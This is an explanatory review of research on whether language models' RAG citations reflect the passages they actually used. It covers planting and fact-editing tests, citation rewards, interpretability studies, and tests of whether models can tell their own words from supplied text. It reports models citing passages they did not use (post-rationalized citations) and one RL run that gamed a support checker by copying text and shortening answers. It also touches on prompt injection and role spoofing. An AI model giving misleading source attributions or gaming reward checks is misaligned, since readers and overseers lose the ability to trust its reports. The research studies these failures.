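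Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrated the difference between the two properties with a question about the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 states only that Berlin has the best nightlife. The table adapts their example to show all four combinations.

| | The cited passage supports the claim | The cited passage doesn't support the claim |
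|---|---|---|
| The model used it | The model reads the answer in document 1 and cites document 1. | The model guesses Berlin because document 2 mentions the city, and cites document 2. |
| The model didn't use it | The model recalls Berlin from training, sees that document 1 agrees, and cites document 1. | The model recalls Berlin from training and cites document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin". |

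Both cases in the bottom row are post-rationalization, where the model answers first and then cites a passage that looks suitable. Wallat and colleagues also require a faithful citation to support the answer, so they would call the top right case unfaithful too. Defining faithfulness by use alone separates citing a passage the model didn't use from citing one that doesn't support the answer.

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when it answers from memory. Wallat and colleagues think it should cite its own memory or leave out the citation. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, think it should cite a supporting document, because the reader needs one to verify the answer. The bottom left case therefore fails one standard and meets the other.

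### Correctness fails too

Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models on questions for which they knew all the necessary evidence, and scored citations only when the model answered correctly. When one passage contained the whole answer, GPT-5.2 always cited it. On MuSiQue, where answers combine several passages, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the necessary ones and Llama-3.1-8B cited 54%. In their example of a missed citation, one document names Kinshasa as the capital of the DR Congo and another reports a coup in Kinshasa. A model asked when there was a coup in the DR Congo's capital may give the right date but fail to cite the document that identifies the capital.

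Search products have the same problem. The AI company Oumi audited Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, by running 4,326 searches in late 2025 and early 2026. Search Engine Land reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But according to The Decoder, the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

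Oumi used its own model to judge whether the cited pages supported the answers, and adjusted the results using a sample checked by hand. An audit like this compares the text of the answer with the text of the pages, so it can't measure whether the model that wrote the answer used those pages.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues suspected that models choose citations partly by matching words. They tested this by planting words from an answer in the wrong passage:

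1. Give the model a question and several passages, and save its answer with the citations.
2. Take a few words from one cited claim and append them to a passage that the model didn't cite for that claim.
3. Run the model again with the altered passage in the prompt.
4. Check whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same claim.

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed for RAG. The planted text was usually a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin", which isn't evidence for anything by itself. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. They concluded that post-rationalization is common, but they tested only one model and didn't measure how often it would have cited these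 passages without the planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that control. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct five passages per question and required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and planted them. In the new answer, they checked only the citation on the sentence most similar to the original.

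In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from the article about him. Passage 4 summarized an episode of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4 and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

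To find the effect of planting, they subtracted the rate without the planted words:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

In the main version of the test, the planted words went into a passage that the search had returned but the model hadn't cited for the claim. The second term is zero here because removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model, which always chose the most probable token, would write the original answer again.

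The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on NQ, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses other web pages and its answers are longer. Khan and Bhuyan couldn't tell which of these differences explains RAGTruth's low rate.

In another version, they replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and planted the words there. To separate the effect of the words from the effect of the swap, they also made the swap without planting the words, and the models cited the new passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases. Planting the words raised the rate at which the base model cited that passage by 2.1 to 10.8 percentage points.

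These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, perhaps partly because of the citation format. Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so it could cite the altered passage as well as the original. A model that gives one citation per sentence would have to cite the altered passage instead of the original. Wallat and colleagues also counted only cases where the planted phrase reappeared in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan found that their four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when they had planted nothing, so this filter doesn't isolate the cases where planting had an effect.

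### A rate of 79% to 90% without any effect

The control matters most when the planted words go into a passage the model has already cited for a different sentence. Khan and Bhuyan first counted any citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer. By this count, the base model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The model had cited every one of these passages before the planting, so this result alone doesn't establish that post-rationalization is very frequent. On NQ, the researchers selected 69 cases in which the model cited the passage without planted words. With planted words, it cited the passage in 58 of them. Planting therefore lowered the citation rate by 16 points on NQ, and by 10 to 21 points across the datasets.

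When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim whose words they had planted, the rate without planting fell to almost zero, and planting raised it by 10.6 to 19.7 points. Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate, where the increase was 10.6 points, compared with 2.9 in the main version. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% comes from the same kind of passage, but it may not share this flaw because they describe counting only citations for the planted statement.

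### Does training on correct answers help?

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained all three from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The reward depended on a check of the final answer and, for R-Search, also on steps in its search, but never on citations. The table shows how often each model's citation followed the planted words in the main version of the test.

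| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent clearly improved. The only statistically significant change was R-Search's increase on RAGTruth, and it was no longer significant when citations anywhere in the answer were counted.

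The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points. That is half the base model's rate on NQ, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large relative improvement. For Search-R1 on NQ, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2.

The agents were also trained to search repeatedly, but here they received five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for the base model, so the rates for the two models come from partly different questions. Khan and Bhuyan had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so they can't isolate its effect. Still, one would expect this lack of improvement from a reward that doesn't depend on the citations.

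### What a moved citation shows

Even when a few pasted words change which passage the model cites, the model may have used the passage it cited originally. In the Heath Ledger case, it may have read the name in passage 1 during the first run and then found its citation by looking for similar words. The first citation would then be faithful, even though the model chose it by an unreliable method. Planting words would have made this method fail in the second run, but it can't change what the model used in the first.

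The second citation could also be faithful. Passage 4 mentions the Joker and now contains the planted words "Heath Ledger plays the". The model may have taken the name from there, especially since its instructions were to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a citation could have moved because the model was following this instruction, and they didn't check a sample of cases by hand. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model produces its answer. They suggest checking this by examining the model's internal states.

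A citation that stays in place doesn't prove faithfulness either. A model could recall Heath Ledger from training and then look for the passage that best supports the claim. If it compared meanings and not just words, it would keep citing passage 1 after the planting. The true share of unfaithful citations on NQ could therefore be lower or higher than 14%.

The test does provide some evidence about source tracking. If a model always cited from a record of where it had read the answer, pasted words could change the citation only by changing where it read. So when the citation changed, either the model had read the answer somewhere new or its citation didn't depend on such a record alone. The position of the pasted words may also have affected the citation, because Khan and Bhuyan always put them at the end of the passage.

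### Changing the fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether the model used the passages. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and ran the model again. They classed the claim as coming from the context if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded most other cases.

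In one example, the edited passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages for the claim.

Across six models, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% to 15.7%, with Llama-3.1-8B the highest. Among Qwen2.5 models, it rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, the 14-billion-parameter model. In the four models larger than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the context. A citation was therefore almost no evidence that the model had read the claim in the passages.

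These percentages depend on how far the new number is from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases, compared with 8.2% for changes of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. So the test partly measures whether a model rejects an implausible date. It is also easy to leave the true number elsewhere in the prompt, where the model can still read it. Before Abbas and colleagues edited the titles and excluded questions containing the number, their rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 18.7% instead of 8.2%.

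Like the conflict test, this test shows what happens when the passages contradict the model's memory, which is uncommon. Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the edited passage even when it knew the original number. It could produce that number without any passages for 220 of the claims, and it followed the passage on 191 of those (87%). Boer and colleagues' probe classed a similar share of answers that a model could give from memory as read from the context, but the two studies used different questions, and only this one involved a conflict.

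Abbas and colleagues also ran an automatic support checker on these claims. It couldn't distinguish between claims from memory and claims from the context, with an average AUROC of 0.51. The checker overlooked changed numbers. None of the edited passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its claims from memory contained the number the model gave, so a careful check of support would have caught the mismatch. Abbas and colleagues argue that any check of support must fail here, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it, but this is true only of the ordinary passages.

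Citations can also leave out passages that influenced the answer. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) delete each of ten documents in turn, regenerate the answer and compare it with the original. They label a document "hallucinated citation" if the model cited it but deleting it had little effect, and "uncited influential" if the reverse is true. In one example, which asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, deleting one cited document had little effect, while deleting any one of seven uncited documents changed the output.

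The count of seven may exaggerate the problem. Faizan and Alharthi set the threshold for influence at the median effect in each example, so about half the documents usually count as influential however small their effects. Their measure also counts a change of wording as an effect. They disabled the deletions in their full run of 7,405 questions, so they have no overall rate.

### Rewarding citations for their influence

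If rewarding correct answers doesn't improve citations, researchers can reward the citations themselves. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, do this by ablation. For a statement $r$, a context $C$ and a set of cited sentences $E$, they compute two scores:

- The necessity score is how far the log-probability of the statement falls when they delete the cited sentences: $\ln p(r \mid C) - \ln p(r \mid C \setminus E)$.
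- The sufficiency score is how well the log-probability holds up when they keep only the cited sentences: $\ln p(r \mid E) - \ln p(r \mid C)$.

The reward is the sum of the two, in which the terms for the full context cancel out:

$$\text{reward}(E) = \ln p(r \mid E) - \ln p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Chuang and colleagues started with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to cite sentences. For each statement in an answer, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N sampling). They then trained the model on about 2,000 questions to prefer the answers with improved citations over the originals. The two answers in each pair made the same statements, so the model could learn only from the citations.

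The improved citations tended to be slightly longer, and at first the model simply learned to cite more. On HotpotQA, its citation F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training data, so that the preferred answer could no longer be identified by its length. The score then rose to 71.5.

Across all five datasets, citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with best-of-N, 77.9 with training and 79.1 with both. Answer quality stayed about the same. The method also worked without LongCite's annotated training data. When Chuang and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B to cite using labels from ContextCite, the score rose from 65.7 to 71.5.

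The reward measures the influence of the cited sentences, but the F1 scores are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether those sentences support the statements, so the results show that the citations provide better support. Best-of-N also selects citations with more influence, because it picks those with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues describe the training as teaching the model to identify the sources it used, but whether the trained model's citations have more influence remains untested.

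Higher influence would still not guarantee that the model names the passage it used. Suppose the context consists of documents A and B. The model gives a statement a probability of 0.95 whenever the prompt contains the fact it states. Without that fact in the prompt, the probability is 0.10, or 0.90 if the model knows the fact from training. The table shows the reward for different citations under these invented figures.

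| Situation | Cite A | Cite A and B | Cite nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A states the fact | 2.25 | 2.25 | −2.25 |
| A and B both state it | 0 | 2.25 | −2.25 |
| Only A states it, and the model already knows it | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

When both documents state the fact, the reward favors citing both, even if the model copied it from A alone. Citing both helps a reader who wants evidence, but it doesn't show which document the model used.

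When the model already knows the fact, citing A scores only about 0.11 higher than citing nothing, so small side effects of deleting text could reverse that ranking. Trinh and colleagues say existing knowledge can distort SelfCite's reward in this way. Citing A also still earns the higher reward if the model answered from memory, although Wallat and colleagues would prefer no citation in that case.

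Abbas and colleagues tested their own versions of SelfCite's two scores, necessity and sufficiency, in a comparison of attribution methods. At distinguishing claims the model drew from memory from those it drew from the context, necessity had an average AUROC of 0.59 and sufficiency 0.67. Both are better than chance, but neither is a reliable guide to whether the model used the passages. SelfCite's reward probably does most to make citations match what the model used when the fact appears in only one place and the model doesn't already know it. In those cases, the passage that supports the claim is usually also the one the model needed.

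Rewarding a model only for making claims its sources support can make its answers less complete. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on an automatic support checker to 98.9 out of 100. The model achieved this by copying sentences from the passages and shortening its answers from 74 words to 14. The share of correct short answers they contained fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

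Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test as a training signal, penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would target a known weakness and need no judge model. But the model could avoid the penalty by comparing meanings instead of words when it looks for a passage to cite, without keeping any record of which passage it had used.

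## What happens inside a model when it writes a citation?

Planting words in a passage can change which passage a model cites, but it doesn't show how the model chooses. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the attention heads and MLPs that lead it to write a citation.

### A bracket or a period

The Uganda prompt is one of their examples. They took short factual questions from the PopQA dataset and ran the model on each one twice. In one run, the prompt contained a relevant document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the other, it contained an irrelevant sentence of the same form and length, which might be "Oslo is the capital of Norway." They instructed the model to use and cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

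The answer began "The capital of Uganda is". After writing "Kampala", the model can open a citation with "[" or end the sentence with a period. The researchers compared the logits of these two tokens, the scores the model computes before converting them into probabilities. They kept only examples that followed a single template and in which the two runs clearly favored opposite tokens.

They then used activation patching to find the components responsible for the difference. If $D$ is the logit of "[" minus the logit of the period, the score of a patch is

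$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

The table works through one patch with invented logits.

| Run | Logit of "[" | Logit of the period | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant document | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Irrelevant document | 12 | 17 | −5 |
| Irrelevant document, one head's output copied from the relevant run | 13 | 16 | −3 |

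The score is $(-3 + 5)/(3 + 5) = 0.25$. Copying this head's output closed a quarter of the gap between the runs, but the model would still end the sentence without a citation. The researchers also patched in the other direction, copying activations from the irrelevant run into the relevant one to see which components were necessary for the citation.

### From a shared name to a citation

The process starts with the name that appears in both the document and the question. An MLP in layer 0 processes "Uganda" in the document, and the result reaches "Uganda" in the question. The question has the same words in both runs, yet copying the model's activation at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation. Van Dort and Heuss interpret this activation as a flag that the document mentions the entity in the question.

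Many heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 then contribute to the decision. In the last steps, at the end of the answer, where the model chooses the next token, components including the MLP in layer 16 and a head in layer 24 raise the logit of "[" relative to that of the period. Because the measure is the difference between these two logits, it can't show whether a component raises the logit of "[" or lowers that of the period.

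The citation process is easier to disrupt than to restore. Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behavior, while copying in a single clean component typically restored only 10% to 30%. If the components' contributions added up, a given component would have the same effect in both directions. The researchers compare the process to an AND gate, which needs several conditions to hold at once, so breaking one condition stops the citation but repairing one does little while others still fail. The comparison is loose, because a strict AND gate wouldn't respond at all to a single repair.

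The 60% is the share of the logit gap that was lost, not the share of citations that disappeared. In the invented example, losing 60% of the gap would lower $D$ from 3 to −1.8, and the model would stop citing. If $D$ had been 6 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, the same loss would lower $D$ from 6 to 1.2, and the model would still cite.

### Turning citations up and down

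The researchers next scaled the outputs of the components they had found. On PopQA questions where the model should have cited the document but didn't, increasing these outputs by 20% restored over 90% of the missing citations and barely affected the answers. Some of the components are necessary for a citation, and reducing their outputs to 60% of normal strength removed 9 of 13 citations of irrelevant documents. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 42% and 87%.

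These results confirm that the components affect whether the model cites, but not that they distinguish a document the model used from one it didn't. When the researchers applied the same change to all of PopQA, strengthening the components' outputs increased the number of correct citations but also slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents, and weakening them reduced both. The best overall result came from an increase of only 10%. The intervention therefore seems to work partly by changing how readily the model cites in general.

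On HotpotQA, where the model has to cite several documents, increasing the same components' outputs had a much smaller absolute effect. The share of answers that cited every required document and no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. A slightly larger increase raised the number of answers that were both correct and correctly cited from 4 to 124 out of 6,808.

The very low starting point probably reflects the prompt and the strict scoring more than the model's ability. The same model cited about half of the necessary passages on MuSiQue when Buchmann and Gurevych put three worked examples in the prompt. The HotpotQA count also excluded phrases such as "from Document 1".

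### Does citing run separately from answering?

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a citation can come from a separate process that relies on shallow cues and runs in parallel with the one producing the answer. Their main reasons are that matching names seem to trigger the citation and that the internal representation of the answer token was not among its most decisive drivers. They would have expected that representation to matter a great deal if the citation depended on how the model had produced the answer.

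The evidence for name matching is incomplete because the relevant document both mentions Uganda and states the answer, while the irrelevant one does neither. By the time the model reaches "Uganda" at the end of the question, attention heads could have brought over both pieces of information. A better test would include a document that mentions Uganda without stating the answer, such as "Uganda exports coffee." If the model cited that document for "Kampala", it would be matching names without checking the fact.

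The layer 0 result is stronger evidence for name matching. At that depth, an activation contains little beyond the word itself, so patching it is close to writing "Uganda" into the irrelevant sentence. The sentence would then read something like "Oslo is the capital of Uganda", which contradicts the model's answer. The patch still made a citation more likely, so the shared name probably explains part of the effect.

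The result for the answer token is harder to interpret. Patching detects only differences between the two runs. If the model answers "Kampala" in both, the activations may contain nearly the same information about that word. Swapping them would then have little effect even if the model decides whether to cite by comparing "Kampala" with the document. A trace of where the answer came from could also form one token earlier, at "is", where the model selects the first token of "Kampala".

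Other results in the same study suggest some overlap between citing and answering. The researchers say that a correct answer token is necessary but not sufficient for a citation. On HotpotQA, strengthening the citation components also raised the share of outputs containing the correct answer from 0.55 to 0.64. Those components may help the model read the documents as well as cite them, but the outputs were also longer, which might explain the increase.

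Van Dort and Heuss didn't map the components that produce the answer, so they couldn't measure the overlap directly. They studied one 8-billion-parameter model with one document at a time, and their patches located components but didn't trace the pathways between them. Basu and colleagues have mapped the heads that Llama-3-8B uses to answer from a document. Disabling the equivalent heads on the Uganda prompt would show whether the model still cites the document when it has to answer from memory.

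### Citing as a relevance check

Part of the citation process may be a check of whether the document is relevant. In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu, Mao and Wen (2025) used the same Llama model and a similar method, but asked the model to answer "yes" or "no" when judging whether a document answered a query. They also found early processing of the document, a middle stage that combined it with the instructions, and a few later heads that controlled the output. The MLP in layer 0 and attention in layer 15 were again important, although their strongest head in layer 15 was different.

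Disabling the 20 heads with the largest effects at the last token lowered the model's F1 score on these judgments from 0.91 to 0.55, close to chance. Disabling 80 random heads had no effect. Liu and colleagues found similar stages in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, so the stages aren't specific to Llama.

A relevance check would fit the instruction in the citation experiment to cite relevant documents. The instructions also told the model never to cite information it hadn't taken from the document, but on the Uganda prompt a relevance check alone would be enough to produce the citation, because it would find documents that support the answer whether or not the model used them.

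Results from Buchmann and Gurevych also fit this account. In one of their datasets, every answer is "yes" or "no", so the model can't find the right document by searching for the words of its answer. When Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, it still picked the right document from among 20 in 99.3% of cases. It could have done this by matching the subject of the question or by understanding the passage. Khan and Bhuyan found that citations moved when they planted words from an answer in a passage. This also suggests that superficial matches matter, but those matches were with the answer rather than the question.

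### Choosing the right number

A model given only one document never has to choose which citation number to write after the bracket. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied that choice in *FACTUM*, using two Llama models that wrote long reports from up to 15 documents. At each citation number, they measured how closely the model's state matched the documents it attended to, how much attention went to the first token of the prompt, how large the MLP updates were, and whether the attention and MLP updates pointed in similar directions.

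Correct citations had larger MLP updates in both models. This seems to conflict with ReDeEP, in which Sun and colleagues linked stronger MLP effects in later layers to hallucinated answers, though ReDeEP measured MLP activity differently and looked at answers, not citation numbers. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the MLPs confirm what the model has read by comparing it with stored knowledge. But the size of an update doesn't show what it contains, and they didn't test whether changing the updates changed the citations.

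A detector combining the four measures distinguished correct from incorrect citations with an AUC of at most 0.737. In the larger model, about a third of the citations it flagged were wrong. An automatic judge had labeled a citation correct if the cited document supported the sentence, so the detector doesn't measure whether the model used the document.

### Components that carry the answer

ARC-JSD, a method from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, looks for the sentence that influenced an answer and then for the components through which it did so. It is a form of leave-one-out attribution. For each sentence $c_i$ it removes from the context $C$, it adds up the change in the model's predictions over the tokens $r_j$ of the original answer:

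$$\text{score}(c_i) = \sum_j \text{JSD}\left(P(r_j \mid C),\ P(r_j \mid C \setminus c_i)\right)$$

Each $P$ is the model's full probability distribution for the next token. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to at most 1 bit. For example, when Qwen2-1.5B answered "A mosquito has two wings" from an article, removing the article's sentence about a pair of wings changed the prediction most at the word "two".

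To find the components involved, Li and colleagues converted the output of each head and MLP into its own next-token prediction, and measured how much this prediction changed when they removed the top sentence. The most affected heads were mainly in later layers, and the most affected MLPs in middle and later layers. Masking the top ten heads changed the output more than masking ten random ones (2.23 compared with 1.53), though the effect of random heads varied a lot, with a spread of 0.76.

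They also weakened the top five heads and MLPs whenever these weren't moving the output towards the answer. On 200 HotpotQA questions, this reduced the share of answers that contradicted the correct answer in the context from 13.4% to 8.2%. Weakening random components reduced it only to 12.7%.

These experiments neither confirm nor contradict the citation study. Li and colleagues traced how a sentence affects the answer, mostly in Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, and didn't examine the token that starts a citation. Both studies found important components in the middle and later layers, but they may not be the same ones. Li and colleagues also suggest that very low scores for every sentence mean the answer came from memory or the passages were irrelevant, but repeated evidence would also produce low scores, as with any leave-one-out method.

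### Can training connect citations to answers?

Training a model to cite doesn't necessarily make it rely on the sources it cites. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) reports that two models of the same general type as Llama learned to put citation markers in suitable places, but when the cited source was removed in tests, their claims didn't depend on it. The paper suggests that the models may have chosen citation numbers based on position or the conversation. As with other removal tests, the models' prior knowledge of the facts could also explain the result.

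Another approach ties the citation more closely to the answer. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) gives each document an identifier token and trains the model to answer and attribute at the same time. The method reads the logits of all the identifiers as the model writes each word of the answer, then combines them into a citation for the whole statement. The paper argues that these logits can capture the causal effect of the context on the answer. Even if they do, this would result from the special training and wouldn't show that ordinary models cite this way.

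There is also evidence that when a model reports its source in a separate step, the report can be linked to how it produced the answer, even without training for this. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), researchers let a model answer, changed selected parts of the information it had stored while processing the text, and then asked where the answer had come from. The changes affected its report, so the report depended on something left over from answering. An inline citation might draw on the same information, but the experiment only tested answers to a direct question.

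## Can a model tell its own words from text it was given?

In a long conversation, the context includes the model's own earlier replies as well as the user's messages. Suppose a model helping to plan a trip guesses that a museum closes at six. If it later treats that as something the user said, it will plan the day around a guess, and the user may not notice that nobody checked it.

### How people judge where a memory came from

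In psychology, source monitoring means judging where a memory came from, and reality monitoring means judging whether one perceived something or only imagined it. Computational Reality Monitoring takes its name from the second term, which comes from a 1981 paper by Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye. Chauvet (2024), in *Memory Traces*, summarizes the central claim that people usually infer a memory's source from its features rather than retrieving a label for it. Memories of real events tend to have more perceptual detail, while memories of imagined ones have more traces of the thinking that produced them. People can infer the wrong source. For example, after hearing "bed", "rest" and "dream", they think of "sleep" so easily that they may later remember hearing it.

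Chauvet gave Mistral 7B a classic memory test, in which it used cues to recall words from a list. With rhyming cues it recalled 11% to 14% of the words, compared with 43% to 45% for people. It often answered with a word closely associated with the cue but not on the list. Chauvet suggested that language models preserve little about where information came from. This is weak evidence, because the test did not require the model to identify a source.

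### What a model has to go on

Unlike human memory, a chat transcript has special markers that show whether each turn belongs to the user, the assistant or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested whether the hidden states of the words inside a turn also encode this role. It trained probes to predict the role from those hidden states, leaving out the markers. The probes also worked on real conversations, although their training data contained none.

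A probe could still learn that tools and people write differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) removed this cue by filling its training conversations with random tokens, so a probe for tool messages couldn't learn anything from wording or style.

Models also represent which character is speaking. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's default assistant, personas it played and characters in stories it wrote. The comparison used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into simpler features. The personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant, but the story characters lacked it. The study covered responses to emotional messages and didn't test whether a model can later report who said what.

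No marker shows whether the model wrote the text in an assistant turn. Developers can put text there themselves, which is called prefilling. If the inserted text is exactly what the model would have written, the model's hidden states are the same as if it had written the text, because they depend only on the text so far and the model's weights. The model therefore has to infer the source, as a person does when judging a memory, and it can recognize inserted text only if it differs from what the model would have written.

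### A source test with word pairs

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts an experiment on people to test whether models can tell words they produced from words a user supplied. For half of the word pairs, the user's message contains both words and the model repeats the second. For the other half, the second word is blank and the model chooses one. The model then labels the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

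They tested four versions of Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, along with Llama 3.3 70B and a larger Llama 4 model. They arranged the conversation in three ways:

- Single turn: the model completes the pair and judges the source in one reply.
- Trial chain: the model does the same steps over four turns.
- Episodic chain: the model completes 10 or 20 pairs, then judges the source of every second word. Each test question shows only the first word of the pair.

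In the first two arrangements, every model identified all of its own words. This is weak evidence that the models can tell their own words from supplied ones, because the blank was still in the prompt and a model that always answered "internal" would also score 100%. Results on supplied words varied more. In the trial chain, Llama 3.3 identified all of them, but the smallest Gemma model identified only 47.9%.

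Some errors began when a model failed to repeat the supplied word. The smallest Gemma model failed to do so on 63.2% of supplied pairs in the single-turn version. If it wrote a different word, "internal" was arguably the right answer, but the scoring counted it as wrong. When the model repeated the word, it always named the source correctly. In the trial chain, it repeated far more words correctly but named the source correctly for only 53.5% of those.

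The episodic chain was much harder. The table shows average accuracy across the six models.

| | Supplied words | Self-generated words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| All runs | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

Ranjan and colleagues say the advantage for supplied words fits Johnson and Raye's theory that perceived items leave richer memory traces. But guessing would average 50%, so the last column suggests that the models mostly leaned towards answering "external". Without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B gave that answer for all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs.

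A measure called $d'$ separates this kind of lean from a real ability to tell the sources apart:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of self-generated words that the model calls internal, and $F$ is the share of supplied words it calls internal. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A model that calls more words internal regardless of their source raises both terms, so $d'$ stays about the same. A $d'$ of zero means the model can't distinguish the sources. The researchers adjusted the shares to avoid infinite values, so a perfect run on the shorter list would score about 2.8.

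Without feedback, most models scored close to zero. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with 2.01 on the shorter list and 1.62 on the longer one.

### Feedback and confidence

In half of the episodic runs, the next message included feedback on whether the model's last answer was right and, during the test, gave the correct source. The table shows that this feedback removed most of the bias towards "external" but did not raise average accuracy. It also made the models more likely to make mistakes when repeating supplied words.

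The shorter list affected models very differently. Llama 3.3's score rose to 2.28, while the smallest Gemma model's fell to −0.95. A negative score means the model tended to pick the wrong source, and −0.95 corresponds to roughly 30% correct if the model favored neither answer.

Guessing wouldn't produce such a low score, and neither would repeating the source named in the latest feedback. A model that did that would be right about 44% of the time, slightly below chance, because a list with five words of each kind then has fewer of that kind left. So the Gemma model probably had some information about the sources and connected it to the wrong answers. Ranjan and colleagues didn't examine its hidden states, so they can't explain why.

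In the first two arrangements, models were more confident when they were right. In the episodic chain, the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Models were 0.06 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points less confident with it. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right.

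One likely reason is that most of the models were close to guessing. If right answers are mostly luck, a model has no basis for more confidence in them. This doesn't explain Llama 3.3, which became more accurate with feedback on the shorter list. Its right answers had higher confidence than its wrong ones in only 34% of pairwise comparisons. That low figure came from differences in confidence between its own words and supplied words. Among supplied words alone, feedback made Llama's confidence a better guide to its accuracy.

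### Why fail when the transcript is still there?

A person taking this test has to remember what happened, but a model can look back at the user's message and check whether the second word was blank, so it could answer correctly without having recorded the source. Poor results therefore don't show that such a record is missing.

Looking back to check where a word came from may be hard. The model has to find the right pair among 10 or 20 and then check the user's message instead of its own reply, which contains the second word in both cases because the model also repeated the supplied words. An attention head that fetches the word from the reply would find it in an assistant turn either way, so the role information that probes detect wouldn't show whether the model generated the word or the user supplied it.

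The models may also have misunderstood which word they were supposed to judge. The test question shows only the first word of each pair, which the user always supplied. A model that judged this word instead of the missing second word would always answer "external", which is close to what the Gemma 3 27B version did. Feedback could have partly corrected this mistake, which would fit the smaller lean toward "external" in the runs with feedback.

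Another possible explanation is that the earliest messages were missing from the context, so the models couldn't look them up. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default settings and don't report whether every conversation fitted. Llama 3.3's results make missing messages unlikely in its own runs, but the other models may have had different limits.

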